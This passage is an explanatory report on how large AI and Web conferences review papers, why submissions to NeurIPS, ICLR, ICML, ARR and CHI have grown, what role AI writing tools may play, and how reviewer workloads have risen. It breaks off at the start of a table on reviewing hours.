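# Submission growth and the strain on peer review at large AI and Web conferences

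## How large computing conferences review papers

In peer review, researchers judge one another's work before publication. Journal editors organise it in most sciences, but in computer science much of the work falls to the organisers of annual conferences. Researchers submit full papers, volunteers in the same field review them, and the organisers publish accepted papers in the conference's proceedings and give their authors a place on the program. Three of the largest such conferences cover machine learning: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Others include AAAI for artificial intelligence as a whole, ACL for computational linguistics, CHI for how people use computers, and The Web Conference for the World Wide Web. Submissions to large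 computing conferences have grown faster than the number of qualified reviewers.

### Why computer scientists publish at conferences

David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman made the case for conferences in a 1999 Computing Research Association memo, *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*. A conference paper reached print in about seven months, compared with one to two years for a journal article. It received four or five evaluations, while a journal article typically received two or three, and its authors presented it to their peers. Patterson, Snyder and Ullman conceded that conferences imposed tight page limits and left little time for polishing. They made the argument mainly for experimental work; theorists more often extended a conference paper into a journal article.

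Grudin's *Conferences, Community, and Technology* traces computer science's preference for conferences over journals to the cost of printing. The field's speed can't fully explain the preference, because neuroscience and physics also move fast and kept their journals. By the early 1980s, most computer scientists had word processors, so authors could prepare decent-looking pages themselves and a conference could hand out its proceedings on the day. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society behind many of the conferences, printed far more copies than there were attendees and sold the surplus cheaply to libraries and by mail. This made conference papers permanent and easy to obtain, which had been the reason for having journals. ACM and its counterpart IEEE later discouraged authors from republishing the same work in a journal, and the conference version became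 the final one. As evidence, Grudin notes that professional societies in Europe and Asia sold no such cheap proceedings, and researchers there stayed with journals for longer.

Once conference papers were permanent, a low acceptance rate became a way to show their quality. CHI accepted a median of 27% of submissions in its first 13 years and 22% in the next 13, when its rate never exceeded 25%. According to Grudin, computer scientists at many American universities persuaded colleagues in other fields to give papers from very selective conferences heavy weight in hiring and promotion, with a 25% acceptance rate as a convenient cutoff.

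The argument is still used in tenure cases. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), the CRA's current advice, calls peer-reviewed conferences the field's primary venue, "on par with or preferred to journals", and cites acceptance rates below 20% as a sign of how competitive they are. Swarthmore College's computer science department gives that document to the committee that decides on tenure, according to its *CS Department Tenure Guidelines*. Acceptances appeal to a committee because it cannot wait ten years to learn whether a candidate's paper mattered, and its members from other departments often cannot judge the paper themselves. Patterson, Snyder and Ullman were already wary of this shortcut in 1999. They called publication useful but indirect evidence of a researcher's influence, and preferred letters from people who knew the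 work.

### From abstract to decision

Program chairs run a conference's review process for the year and make the final decisions. Under them, senior area chairs each oversee a group of area chairs, about 15 at ICLR 2026 and about ten at NeurIPS 2026. Each area chair handles a batch of papers, finds reviewers and follows up with them, and recommends a decision on each paper. The reviewers read the papers and write the reports. All of them are researchers who do this alongside their regular jobs, and many have submitted their own papers to the same conference.

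Nearly all of the work happens on OpenReview, a website shared by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, where authors upload papers and reviewers post their reports. Every participant has a profile listing past employers and collaborators, and organisers use these profiles to avoid assigning a paper to its authors' colleagues, advisers or recent co-authors. Conferences differ in how much they show outsiders. ICLR opens the reviews to everyone when the authors receive them, lets any logged-in reader comment, and afterwards keeps every submission online under its authors' names, including rejected and withdrawn ones. NeurIPS publishes reviews only for accepted papers, and gives a rejected paper's authors two weeks to choose to make the paper public.

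For its 2027 conference, ICLR set an abstract deadline of 18 September 2026 and a paper deadline of 25 September. Authors had to submit an abstract and a complete author list by the first date, and nobody could add names later. The abstract is due first so that reviewers can mark the submissions they would like to review, a process called bidding, while the authors are still writing. The main text may be up to nine pages long. ICLR grants no extensions, and after the paper deadline it refuses corrections "no matter how small" until the reviews are out. A single deadline treats everyone alike, but every paper then needs reviewers in the same few weeks. Computational linguists have tried to spread out the work through ARR (2024), a shared reviewing service that runs in two-month cycles.

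The organisers first remove papers that break the rules, without giving them a full review. This is called desk rejection. It applies to papers that reveal their authors, exceed the page limit or are already under review elsewhere. Program chairs may delegate the checking. The *Area Chair (AC) Guidelines* for AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, list this check first among an area chair's duties.

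The organisers then assign reviewers by combining the bids with software scores for how well each reviewer's own publications match each paper. At ICLR 2026, the system assigned three reviewers to a paper. The area chair could replace two of them and had to add a fourth by hand as a backup. ICML also starts with four reviewers but requires only three high-quality reviews, because some reviewers will miss the deadline. If too few reviews arrive, the area chair looks for emergency reviewers and, as a last resort, writes a review.

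Reviewing is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not see each other's names. This is meant to keep an author's reputation or university from influencing the decision. The protection is partial, since all three conferences let authors post the same paper publicly under their own names while it is under review, and can only tell reviewers not to look for it. During the ICLR 2026 round, a fault in OpenReview exposed the identities of authors and reviewers, and people who exploited it circulated the details for 45% of the conference's papers. ICLR found that outsiders then harassed reviewers and offered them bribes.

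A reviewer reads the paper, looks up related work, and writes a report with a summary, strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors, and a score. ICLR suggests that reviewers answer four questions before recommending acceptance or rejection: what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated and properly placed in the existing literature, whether the evidence supports the claims, and whether the work adds knowledge of value to the community. A paper does not need to beat the best existing results to be accepted.

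The authors then reply to the reviews in a rebuttal before the decision. Conferences differ more at this stage than at any other. ICLR lets authors upload a revised paper, although reviewers may ignore changes that depart too far from the original. NeurIPS allows only text, up to 10,000 characters per review, and judges the paper as first submitted. ICML permits a rebuttal, one follow-up from the reviewer and one from the author, each of at most 5,000 characters. In 2026 NeurIPS began asking area chairs for a preliminary verdict before the rebuttal, so that authors know which objections matter. An area chair can warn them that the reviewers' reservations are probably too serious to answer in the time available, list the few points that would change the outcome, or say that the paper is nearly certain to be accepted.

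After the rebuttal, the reviewers and the area chair confer in private. At ICLR 2026, area chairs could call a video meeting to discuss borderline papers. The area chair then writes a meta-review that weighs the reports and the rebuttal and recommends a decision. Area chairs are supposed to judge the reasons in the reviews, not just average the scores, and they may overrule the reviewers. If the reviewers were unanimous, NeurIPS expects an area chair who overrules them to write a justification as thorough as a full review, and it tells reviewers that this seldom happens. Senior area chairs compare recommendations across their group to keep standards consistent, and take the hard cases to the program chairs. ICLR 2027 decisions are due on 16 December, less than twelve weeks after the paper deadline.

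The number of papers a large conference can accept is less clear than its low acceptance rate suggests. Traditionally, an accepted paper is both published in the proceedings and presented at the conference, which has a limited number of slots. Organisers cannot easily solve this by adding conferences. In *Program Committee Overload in Systems*, Birman and Schneider (2009) point out that a researcher can attend only so many a year, so only a few venues can promise an influential audience. Large conferences have eased the limit by presenting most papers as posters. ICLR reports that it accepted 5,357 papers in 2026 and selected 224 of them for talks. ICML will publish a paper even if no author attends. The official instructions set no quota. NeurIPS tells reviewers that they need not match the conference's acceptance rate, and ICML asks area chairs to avoid phrases such as "only accept if there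 is enough space". Even so, ICLR accepted 32% of submissions in 2025 and 27% in 2026, which suggests that committees have a rough idea of the right share to accept.

### What reviewers judge

The ICLR chairs began their explanation of the 2027 rules with the reasons for reviewing papers instead of giving a poster to anyone who wants one. They consider the most important purpose to be selection, since nobody can read all the research in machine learning and some procedure has to pick out the findings that deserve wide attention. They say review also improves the work, because authors prepare more carefully when they expect scrutiny and receive criticism they can use. It makes research more credible to people who cannot check it but must make policy or business decisions that depend on it, and it helps institutions allocate jobs, tenure, grants and computing power.

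The purposes of peer review compete for reviewers' time. A reviewer looking for the best papers can pass quickly over the weak ones, but improving the work requires detailed comments on them. An official relying on a result mostly needs it to be right, while a tenure committee wants to know how the paper ranks.

The chairs distinguish between a paper's correctness and its significance, both of which reviewers judge. A paper is correct if convincing evidence accompanies its main claims, and significant if its finding is new, unexpected and important. A paper can meet one standard without meeting the other. The chairs regard correctness as mostly objective, though verifying it can take a huge amount of work. They call significance "entirely subjective", a matter of a research community's shared taste.

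NeurIPS asks reviewers for separate marks from 1 to 4 for quality, clarity, significance and originality, and then for an overall score from 1 to 6 that no formula ties to the others. Two careful reviewers can therefore agree on all four marks and still disagree about whether to accept a paper, because one gives more weight to rigour and the other to surprise. At least one conference has tried setting the weights itself. In 2006 the chairs of OSDI, a conference on operating systems, collected no overall score and instead calculated one from the marks for technical quality, novelty and presentation. Conferences also differ in how much significance they ask for. ICML's instructions favour accepting any sound, well-written paper that does not repeat earlier work and is useful to some part of its community, which is a milder test than "new, unexpected, and important".

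### An old complaint

The OSDI example comes from *Before and After WOWCS*, a survey by Mogul and Anderson written around an April 2008 workshop on how to run conferences in computer systems, the field of operating systems and networks. Organisers in the field were already struggling with rising submissions. Mogul and Anderson listed questions that nobody had answered, including how often rejected papers came back at another conference, whether very large committees made worse decisions, and how random the decisions were. Some conferences had let less experienced researchers run a "shadow" committee on the same submissions. These committees seldom chose anything close to the official program, but inexperience could have explained the difference. The obvious test was to have two equally qualified committees judge the same papers. Mogul and Anderson thought this was probably not worth the effort,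 but NeurIPS did it in 2014.

In 2009 the field's general magazine, *Communications of the ACM*, took up the argument with four essays. Grudin writes that they all blamed conference publishing for short-term research timed to deadlines, a reviewing burden that drove away prominent researchers, and rejection rates so high that they favored cautious work. Birman and Schneider gave the fullest account of how this happens. They argued that reviewers with too many papers look for flaws because that is the quickest way to shrink the pile. An ambitious paper takes longer to understand and usually has more unresolved problems, so it loses to a modest one that is neatly done. Meanwhile, senior people tire of the load and stop serving on committees, so service loses the prestige and good company that had made it attractive. Birman and Schneider drew on long experience but offered no measurements, so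 their essay shows that insiders believed there was a bias towards safe work, but not how large it was.

Birman and Schneider also blamed authors' incentives. Leading systems conferences had once shown reviewers the authors' names, so anyone who submitted half-finished work risked looking foolish in front of the field's best researchers. Anonymous submission removed that risk, and detailed reviews for everybody added a reward, so authors began using program committees to get free feedback. Birman and Schneider proposed to stop writing detailed reviews for the bottom two-thirds of submissions and to give journals back some of their old importance. Grudin doubted both remedies. He thought a return to journals was unlikely after so many careers had been built on conferences, and that withholding useful reviews was hard to square with the field's pride in its standards. He was more concerned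 about the social damage, since a meeting that turns away three-quarters of those who want to speak soon stops being a place where a community gathers. ICLR's practice of attaching names to rejected papers restores some of the risk of embarrassment that anonymous submission had removed. Its chairs now defend the practice on similar grounds, arguing that people who ask for a reviewer's time should be willing to stand behind what they sent.

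The committee in Birman and Schneider's example had 200 submissions, whereas ICLR 2026 received 19,525 valid ones, for which 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews.

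## How many papers are submitted and why the number rises

ICLR's figure of 19,525 covers only valid submissions. A conference can count its submissions at several points, and the number shrinks at each one. Yom-Tov (2025) reports these counts for The Web Conference 2025 in *Insights from serving as one of TheWebConference 2025 Program Chairs*. Authors registered 2,846 abstracts and uploaded 2,496 full papers a week later. The program chairs desk rejected 434 of these because they broke the guidelines, were under review at several conferences at once or were irrelevant to the conference. Reviewers received the other 2,062, and the chairs accepted 409, which is just under 20% of reviewed papers, 16% of full papers or 14% of abstracts.

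### Counts by conference

Most conferences publish only one or two of these numbers, and not always the same ones. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* gives the number of valid papers in the main track, excluding the separate tracks for datasets and position papers. *Insights Into the Papers Track First Round Outcomes* (Mayer, Freeman and Zaga) counts complete papers at CHI. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) covers five years of ICLR papers that received public ratings. It leaves out desk rejections but includes most papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews.

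The remaining figures are less direct. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) takes its 2026 total for NeurIPS from RIKEN, a Japanese research institute. *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026) describes a study of ICML's reviewing rules that covered 24,661 submissions. *What is the purpose of ACL conferences?* (Reiter) gives rounded totals for two equivalent cycles of ARR, the reviewing service for computational linguists.

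| Venue | Conference year | Submissions | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2020 | 9,467 | Submissions, from NeurIPS |
| NeurIPS | 2025 | 21,575 | Valid main-track papers, from NeurIPS |
| NeurIPS | 2026 | 30,709 | Submissions, type not specified, from Arbuzov and colleagues |
| ICLR | 2017 | 490 | Submissions |
| ICLR | 2023 | 4,833 | Papers with ratings, from Arbuzov and colleagues |
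| ICLR | 2024 | 6,954 | Same |
| ICLR | 2025 | 11,423 | Same |
| ICLR | 2026 | 18,791 | Same |
| ICLR | 2026 | 19,525 | Valid papers, from ICLR |
| ICLR | 2027 | 40,458 | Papers with ratings on 6 November 2026, from Arbuzov and colleagues |
| ICML | 2026 | 24,661 | Submissions in a study, from Voss |
| AAAI | 2025 | about 13,000 | Submissions, type not specified |
| AAAI | 2026 | nearly 29,000 | Submissions, type not specified |
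| ARR | 2025, one cycle | about 8,000 | Submissions, from Reiter |
| ARR | 2026, same cycle | about 17,000 | Submissions, from Reiter |
| CHI | 2023 | 3,182 | Complete papers, from Mayer and colleagues |
| CHI | 2024 | 4,046 | Same |
| CHI | 2025 | 5,014 | Same |
| CHI | 2026 | 6,730 | Same |
| The Web Conference | 2025 | 2,496 | Full papers, from Yom-Tov |

Adding up the column would not give the number of papers written, since a paper that one conference rejects often goes to the next.

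The 2026 figure for NeurIPS is uncertain. Raffel, in *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, puts it at around 40,000, up from around 20,000 the year before, but does not say what the number covers. It could be that much higher than a count of main-track papers if it counts abstracts or all tracks together. The more exact figure is better to use until NeurIPS publishes its own breakdown.

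The gap is wider for ICLR 2027. On 8 October 2026, the computer scientist Hiemstra (2026) wrote on Mastodon that the conference had received 60,000 papers. A month later, only 40,458 had public ratings. The organisers had desk rejected another 1,682 and authors had withdrawn 492, according to the source that Arbuzov and colleagues used. These total 42,632, about 17,400 fewer than Hiemstra's number.

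The 60,000 most likely counts abstracts, which ICLR collects before the papers. An author can register an abstract and never finish the paper. This explanation would mean that about 29% of the abstracts never became papers, compared with 12% at The Web Conference 2025. The true share would be smaller if some papers had no ratings yet in early November. Hiemstra also attached a post by the AI researcher Denny Zhou, which announced that ICLR 2027 had received more submissions than all earlier years combined. This is wrong if only rated papers are counted, because the four conferences from 2023 to 2026 alone add up to 42,001. The table in Zhou's post ends with 55,972 for 2026. That number is probably the total for all the conferences up to then, not a count for ICLR 2027, because ICLR 2026 had only 19,525 valid papers.

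Gutierrez and Hernández (2026) wrote in *On the Meaning of the Web as an Object of Study* that submissions to The Web Conference grew from roughly 1,000 in 2010 to "circa 8,000" in 2025, but they cited no source for either number. Yom-Tov, who ran the 2025 review process, reported exact figures for each stage, and the count of 2,496 full papers is the more reliable figure. Even the number of abstracts was little more than a third of 8,000, and workshops and other tracks would have needed more than 5,000 papers to make up the difference.

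### How the choice of count changes the growth rate

To compare periods of different lengths, divide the last count by the first, take the root for the number of years between them, and subtract one:

annual growth = (last count ÷ first count)^(1 ÷ years) − 1

Gutierrez and Hernández's figures put submissions to The Web Conference at about 1,000 in 2010 and 8,000 in 2025. That is growth of 15% a year (8^(1/15) − 1), which doubles submissions every five years. Using Yom-Tov's count of 2,496 full papers instead of 8,000 lowers growth to 6% a year, and doubling then takes more than eleven years. Both calculations start from the same approximate figure of 1,000. The Web Conference has a heavy workload, but these figures are not enough to conclude that its submissions have exploded.

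The effect is just as large over a single year. Rated papers at ICLR rose from 18,791 in 2026 to 40,458 in 2027, an increase of 115%. Comparing Hiemstra's popular figure of 60,000 with the 19,525 valid papers from 2026 gives an increase of 207%, roughly a tripling, but that calculation probably compares abstracts with papers.

The starting year also affects the growth rate. NeurIPS submissions grew by 18% a year from 2020 to 2025, but they dipped to 9,122 in 2021 and grew by 24% a year from then to 2025. From 2025 to 2026 they grew by 42%. Mayer, Freeman and Zaga made a related mistake in their post about CHI. They put the increase since 2023 at 57%, but their own counts give 112%. The 57% figure fits the increase from 2023 to 2025.

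Growth has sped up even when papers are counted consistently. Rated papers at ICLR rose by 44% in 2024, by 64% in each of the next two years, and by 115% in 2027. Arbuzov and colleagues extended the 2023–2025 trend of 54% a year and projected about 26,400 papers for 2027. The actual count was about 14,000 higher, and they could not explain the excess.

### A growing field

The simplest explanation is that more people now do this research. NeurIPS had 1,354 attendees in 2010 and about 26,400 registrants in 2025, according to a NeurIPS fact sheet. Between 2023 and 2025, when the conference met in person, registrations rose by 61% and submissions by 75%. If registrations followed the number of active researchers, most of the growth in submissions in that period would come from additional people. But the comparison is rough, because attendance rises partly as a result of submissions. NeurIPS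 accepts about a quarter of its papers each year, so more submissions mean more accepted papers and more authors who come to present them.

The NeurIPS program chairs also say the field is attracting people from other disciplines, ranging from statistical physics to psychology. The ICLR chairs likewise point to newcomers, and add that much of the growth in machine learning research came before AI tools were good enough to play a substantial part in it.

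Records from arXiv, the website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, support the chairs on the timing. The physicist Contaldi (2026) looked for the dates at which growth there changed speed. He modelled the logarithm of the monthly number of new papers as a line that can bend:

ln N(t) = a + bt + c₁ · max(0, t − τ₁) + c₂ · max(0, t − τ₂) + seasonal terms

Here N(t) is the number of papers posted in month t, with t measured in years, and b is the initial slope. Steady percentage growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The slope changes by c₁ at date τ₁ and by c₂ at τ₂. Contaldi tested every month by computer as a possible bend, and kept a bend only if it improved the fit by more than enough to justify the added complexity. Other terms adjusted for the pandemic and the number of weekdays in each month.

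After the pandemic, growth in arXiv submissions first accelerated in mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. From January 2022 to November 2025, papers listed under computer science grew by 24% a year and those in its AI category by 47%. Papers with no computer science listing grew by 8%, close to arXiv's long-run average. Growth in other fields did not accelerate, as it should have if chatbots had been raising output everywhere. Contaldi concludes that the expansion of AI research drove the growth of those years. He is less sure when the first acceleration began, because the data cannot separate it from the recovery after the pandemic. Paper counts also cannot show how much of the expansion came from new researchers and how much from established ones writing more.

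### Careers and prestige

Reiter suspects that much of the increase at ARR comes from people who need a certain number of papers in good venues to start or finish a PhD, get a job or earn a promotion. The ICLR chairs also blame competition for jobs, which they say pushes both new and established researchers to produce more. Researchers can submit more papers without doing more research by dividing one project into several papers. In 2026, ICML's organisers complained of "thinly sliced contributions", meaning large numbers of papers with small variations on one theme.

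All this is informed opinion, and career pressure is not new. Universities were already rewarding publication counts in 1999, when Patterson, Snyder and Ullman warned against relying on them. Such long-standing pressure cannot explain why submissions to ICLR doubled in one particular year, unless it suddenly became stronger or something made it easier to act on.

The editors of *Organization Science*, a management journal, tested the second possibility in *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026). In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas launched a list of approved business journals, and some schools changed where they published in response. The editors treated that change as a sign that a school paid close attention to publication counts. After the release of ChatGPT, AI-written text increased more in submissions from those schools than in submissions from others. This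 is evidence that incentives influence how people use AI. But the editors measured the amount of AI writing, so the test does not show how many additional papers the incentives produced. Business schools may also differ from computer science departments.

Gutierrez and Hernández think prestige best explains the rise in submissions to The Web Conference. The conference has the top grade, A*, in the CORE ranking of computing conferences, and they argue that this attracts researchers from AI and language processing who want a prestigious publication, whether or not their work concerns the Web. Once papers unrelated to the Web appear in the program, researchers who study the Web find the conference less useful and leave, which makes it easier for more outsiders to fit in.

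Their evidence comes from serving on program committees, and they illustrate the influx with the unsupported growth figure of 8,000. A count of authors by home field would be a better test. Even if they are right, prestige mostly determines where researchers send a paper. It can fill one conference at the expense of another, but NeurIPS, ICLR, AAAI, ARR and CHI have all grown at the same time. Prestige could raise total submissions only if it led researchers to write more papers or to send each one to more conferences in turn.

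### Cheaper writing with AI

Organisers now routinely connect growth with AI. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post on arXiv's blog, Boboris (2026) wrote that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce papers, and that nobody now knows what that limit is. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, which is growth of about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two. The ICLR chairs write that AI can now produce "paper-shaped objects" for people who cannot check the claims in them. They also report that much of the latest rise at conferences has come from papers with no author qualified to review.

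Making papers easier to write makes more submissions likely, but it does not prove that AI caused the increase at any given conference. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, also concludes that easier production "does not establish a causal increase in submissions". The best evidence on whether AI increases submissions comes from outside the large AI conferences.

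Contaldi found a second bend in arXiv's growth between December 2025 and February 2026. It followed the release in the last quarter of 2025 of models that could do long research and writing tasks with little supervision. No earlier model release coincided with a bend. To compare fields, he projected each field's pre-December 2025 trend forward ten months and measured how far submissions departed from it.

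| arXiv papers | Annual trend, 2022 to November 2025 | Growth in January–September 2025 | Growth in January–September 2026 | Departure from trend after November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 47% | 41% | 43% | −5% |
| Computational linguistics | 44% | 21% | 19% | −21% |
| Machine learning | 18% | 20% | 25% | +6% |
| All computer science | 24% | 24% | 33% | +6% |
| No computer science listing | 8% | 10% | 28% | +17% |
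| Mathematics, no computer science listing | 7% | 6% | 44% | +27% |

Contaldi reports that the 2026 surge is absent from the AI categories. The table shows that papers in artificial intelligence were still growing by 43% a year, about as fast as mathematics, but this was not an acceleration, since their earlier trend was already 47% a year. A category with a trend that high has to grow enormously to rise above it. Machine learning, the subject closest to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, did speed up a little, though the evidence for a change in its trend is weak.

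Avasthi (2026) reports that the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold between September 2024 and September 2026, while Contaldi's growth rates imply that it only doubled over about the same period. Contaldi counted every paper that listed the category, including those whose main subject was something else. A count of only the papers with artificial intelligence as their main subject might have grown faster. Avasthi does not explain how she arrived at her figure.

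Contaldi connects the second bend with AI agents partly because the increase was largest in subjects where a researcher can do everything at a desk. Within mathematics, the number of papers in differential geometry nearly tripled in a year, while the more computational subjects of numerical analysis and optimisation grew by 60%. In high-energy physics, growth in theory papers rose from 4% to 22%, while growth in experimental papers slowed from 14% to 11%.

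The number of single-author papers also rose, by 70% in mathematics and by 44% in quantitative biology, even though total output in quantitative biology fell. In experimental particle physics, where large collaborations make the measurements, the share of single-author papers did not rise. Contaldi reports that for his own paper, an AI agent collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours. He estimates that this work would otherwise have taken at least a week.

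The pattern is suggestive but has gaps. When each field is compared with its own trend, experimental high-energy physics shows about the same excess as theoretical, although the experimental figure is much less certain. In the one survey Contaldi could find, mathematicians were the least likely of the scientists asked to use a popular AI coding agent, yet mathematics grew most. He suggests that growth depends on how well AI performs a field's central task, not on how many people use a particular product. This explanation is plausible, but he proposed it after seeing the results. He also acknowledges that an unrelated change in the theoretical fields in early 2026 would look the same in his data, though he knows of no such change.

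CHI divides its papers among 18 subcommittees, which allows a partial check on whether AI is driving the growth. Submissions rose in nearly all of them, but stayed roughly level for three years in the subcommittee for building new devices. This is what we would expect if AI mainly speeds up work at a desk, but submissions also stayed level in visualization, which doesn't need a workshop.

A handful of prolific accounts is unlikely to be the source of most of the growth. Contaldi compared the mathematics papers posted in September 2025 with those posted a year later and found that about two-thirds of the growth came from a larger number of distinct authors, 18% from more papers per author, and 15% from smaller teams. In October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported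 that arXiv still received a record 42,152 papers that month, 52% more than in October 2025. Co-authors can take turns submitting, so the rise despite the limit does not rule out prolific groups as a source.

Contaldi cites a study of individual scientists by Kusumegi and colleagues, who reported that those who began writing with language models then posted between 24% and 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. Critics have challenged the study's method, which dated each scientist's adoption from the first month in which a detector flagged one of their abstracts. A scientist who posts four papers in a month has four chances of being flagged, so the supposed date of adoption tends to fall in a productive period. When the critics assigned placebo adoption dates, the same rule still produced an apparent rise in output.

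*Organization Science* has the most detailed figures for a single venue. Gartenberg and colleagues applied Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, to the abstracts of submissions received since January 2021. The journal received 42% more papers between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. The number of papers with little or no AI writing fell, and papers with more of it made up the entire increase. The editors conclude that the rise is due mainly to AI and not to growth in their field.

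The counts alone don't establish this conclusion. If the number of papers had grown for some other reason while most authors started using AI to write their abstracts, the journal would have seen the same decline in one group and the same rise in the other. To separate the two cases, the editors would need to know which papers would not have been written without AI. In addition, the last twelve months of the period the editors describe as before ChatGPT came after its release in November 2022. If AI was already adding papers in those months, the comparison understates the rise.

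Pangram's developers scanned 19,490 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and found that AI had written all of the text in 1% and more than half of it in 9%, according to daily.dev's *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI*, a summary of an article in *Nature*. That is between 1,750 and 1,950 papers, depending on whether the second group includes the first. ICLR gained about 7,400 rated papers that year, so the flagged papers would account for only about a quarter of the increase, even if nobody would have written them without AI. AI could still have contributed to the rest by speeding up experiments, coding and editing, which the scan does not measure.

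The timing of growth at other conferences does not suggest a single cause either. Submissions to AAAI more than doubled from the 2025 conference to the 2026 one, but the 2026 papers were due in the summer of 2025, before the release of the models that Contaldi connects with the second bend. CHI's 34% rise in 2026 also came too early for those models to have caused it. The later jumps at NeurIPS, ARR and ICLR do fit the arrival of AI agents.

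ICLR's growth is the hardest to explain, because its number of rated papers rose by 115% in a year when machine learning papers on arXiv grew by about 25%. Some authors may have posted their papers to arXiv after the deadline or not posted them there. Others may have submitted work that they would previously have sent elsewhere, or that another conference had already rejected. Matching the ICLR submissions against arXiv and earlier conferences would show how many of the additional papers were new.

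## Who reviews, and how much work each reviewer gets

A paper that another conference has already rejected needs as many reviewers as a new one. Program chairs therefore have to find people for the full count, whatever caused the growth. Three numbers determine how much work each reviewer gets on average:

reviewer load = (papers × reviews per paper) ÷ reviewers

ICLR 2026 had 76,139 reviews, or about 4.2 for each of its 18,054 reviewers and 3.9 for each of its 19,525 valid submissions. ICLR made decisions on only 13,763 of those submissions, but the review count appears to include reviews of papers that authors later withdrew. At The Web Conference 2025, Yom-Tov and the other chairs sent each of 2,062 papers to five reviewers. They received an average of 4.6 reviews per paper, and the average load was 3.3 papers per reviewer, which implies a pool of about 2,900 reviewers.

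Reviewers had similar loads when conferences were far smaller. According to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), NeurIPS gave most reviewers four papers in 2014, and nobody more than five. As submissions grow, chairs can keep loads steady by recruiting reviewers at the same rate or by collecting fewer reviews per paper. For ICLR 2027, Arbuzov and colleagues counted 3.09 reviews per paper by early November 2026, down from between 3.8 and 4.1 in the previous four years. Matching the ICLR 2026 average would have taken about 33,000 more reviews.

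ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* reports that submissions rose by 62% between the January and May cycles, from 10,518 to 17,087. The number of qualified reviewers rose by only 23%, from 8,633 to 10,636, and the number of area chairs barely changed, from 1,415 to 1,424. If every paper gets three reviews, the load rises from 3.7 to 4.8 reviews per reviewer. The number of papers per area chair rises from about seven to twelve. The organisers responded by assigning more reviews to submitting authors.

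The workload of senior area chairs can also rise while the average load per reviewer stays flat. Zhong (2026), in *Want Better ML Reviews?*, counts 195 senior area chairs for 15,671 submissions at NeurIPS 2024, or about 80 each. At NeurIPS 2025, 199 senior area chairs handled 21,575 submissions, or about 108 each.

Some papers also take more work to review than others. In 2025, the NeurIPS chairs noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end a long exchange with the authors, then stayed silent or critical when they conferred with the area chair. The chairs attributed this to fatigue, because authors now argue their case at greater length. Reviewing four papers may therefore have taken more work in 2025 than in 2014.

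### Recruiting enough people who know the subject

Two pools of reviewers with the same load can differ greatly in experience. If the number of reviewers grows by a fraction g in a year, at least g ÷ (1 + g) of the larger pool did not review the year before, even if nobody leaves. ICLR 2027 had collected 125,048 first-round reviews by early November. At the 2026 load of 4.2 reviews per reviewer, that would take about 29,700 reviewers, at least 39% of whom would not have reviewed for ICLR 2026.

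Some of those people would have reviewed for other conferences. But the large machine learning conferences have been sharing reviewers for years, which limits how many more they can borrow from one another. ICLR (2022) merged its reviewer database with those of NeurIPS and ICML to reach more than 11,000 people. It also set up a mentoring scheme for new reviewers, because it considered the existing pool almost closed, with no clear way for newcomers to join.

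The NeurIPS 2025 chairs needed 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs, and they write that recruiting on this scale makes it more likely that less experienced people will handle a paper. They had to take more area chairs from self-nomination forms, so more area chairs were new to the job. Existing reviewers lacked the background for some subjects that newcomers brought in, and even experienced reviewers struggled with topics so new that they had few experts. Kim, Lee and Lee (2025), in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, found that on average 17% of the 20 most common research keywords at a major AI conference change each year.

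NeurIPS also had a security reason for matching papers and reviewers less closely. The chairs were worried about fake reviewer accounts and collusion rings, groups of researchers who arrange to review one another's papers favourably, so they gave less weight to reviewers' bids and more to the matching software. They think this probably introduced different errors, but they accepted those in order to disrupt the rings.

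It is harder to show that inexperience has made reviews worse. At The Web Conference 2025, senior reviewers such as professors reported more confidence than students did, but the two groups gave similar scores for novelty and quality. At ICLR, reviewers' average confidence in their own judgement stayed at 3.6 out of 5 from 2023 to 2025, and ratings of the same paper differed slightly less in 2025 than in 2023. Student reviewers are also not new. In a survey of 46 experienced reviewers for ISMIR, a conference on music and computing, almost half had started reviewing for it during a PhD. But scores and self-rated confidence cannot show whether a reviewer missed a broken proof or failed to recognise an old idea, which are the mistakes that expertise should prevent.

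### The cost in hours

Arbuzov and colleagues estimate reviewing time by assuming that each review takes three hours. At that rate, the 125,048 first-round reviews for ICLR 2027 took about 375,000 hours, or 188 working years of 2,000 hours each. Each additional hour per review would add about 63 working years. In their proposal for redesigning peer review, they instead assume two hours per review and estimate 92 working years for NeurIPS 2026, with three reviews for each of its 30,709 submissions. At three hours per review, the NeurIPS estimate would be 138 working years, so the published totals for the two conferences are not directly comparable.

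Surveys of reviewers give a wider range. The ISMIR reviewers estimated three hours per review on average, but individual answers ran from 30 minutes to eight hours, and one respondent said they had never measured it. Journal reviewers report longer times. *Scientific sinkhole* gives about four hours for a first review and two for reviewing a revision. *The political economy of academic publishing* gives an average of 7.35 hours among Austrian social scientists and cites an earlier estimate of five.

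| Hours per review | Where the figure comes from | Total hours, ICLR 2027 first round | Working years |
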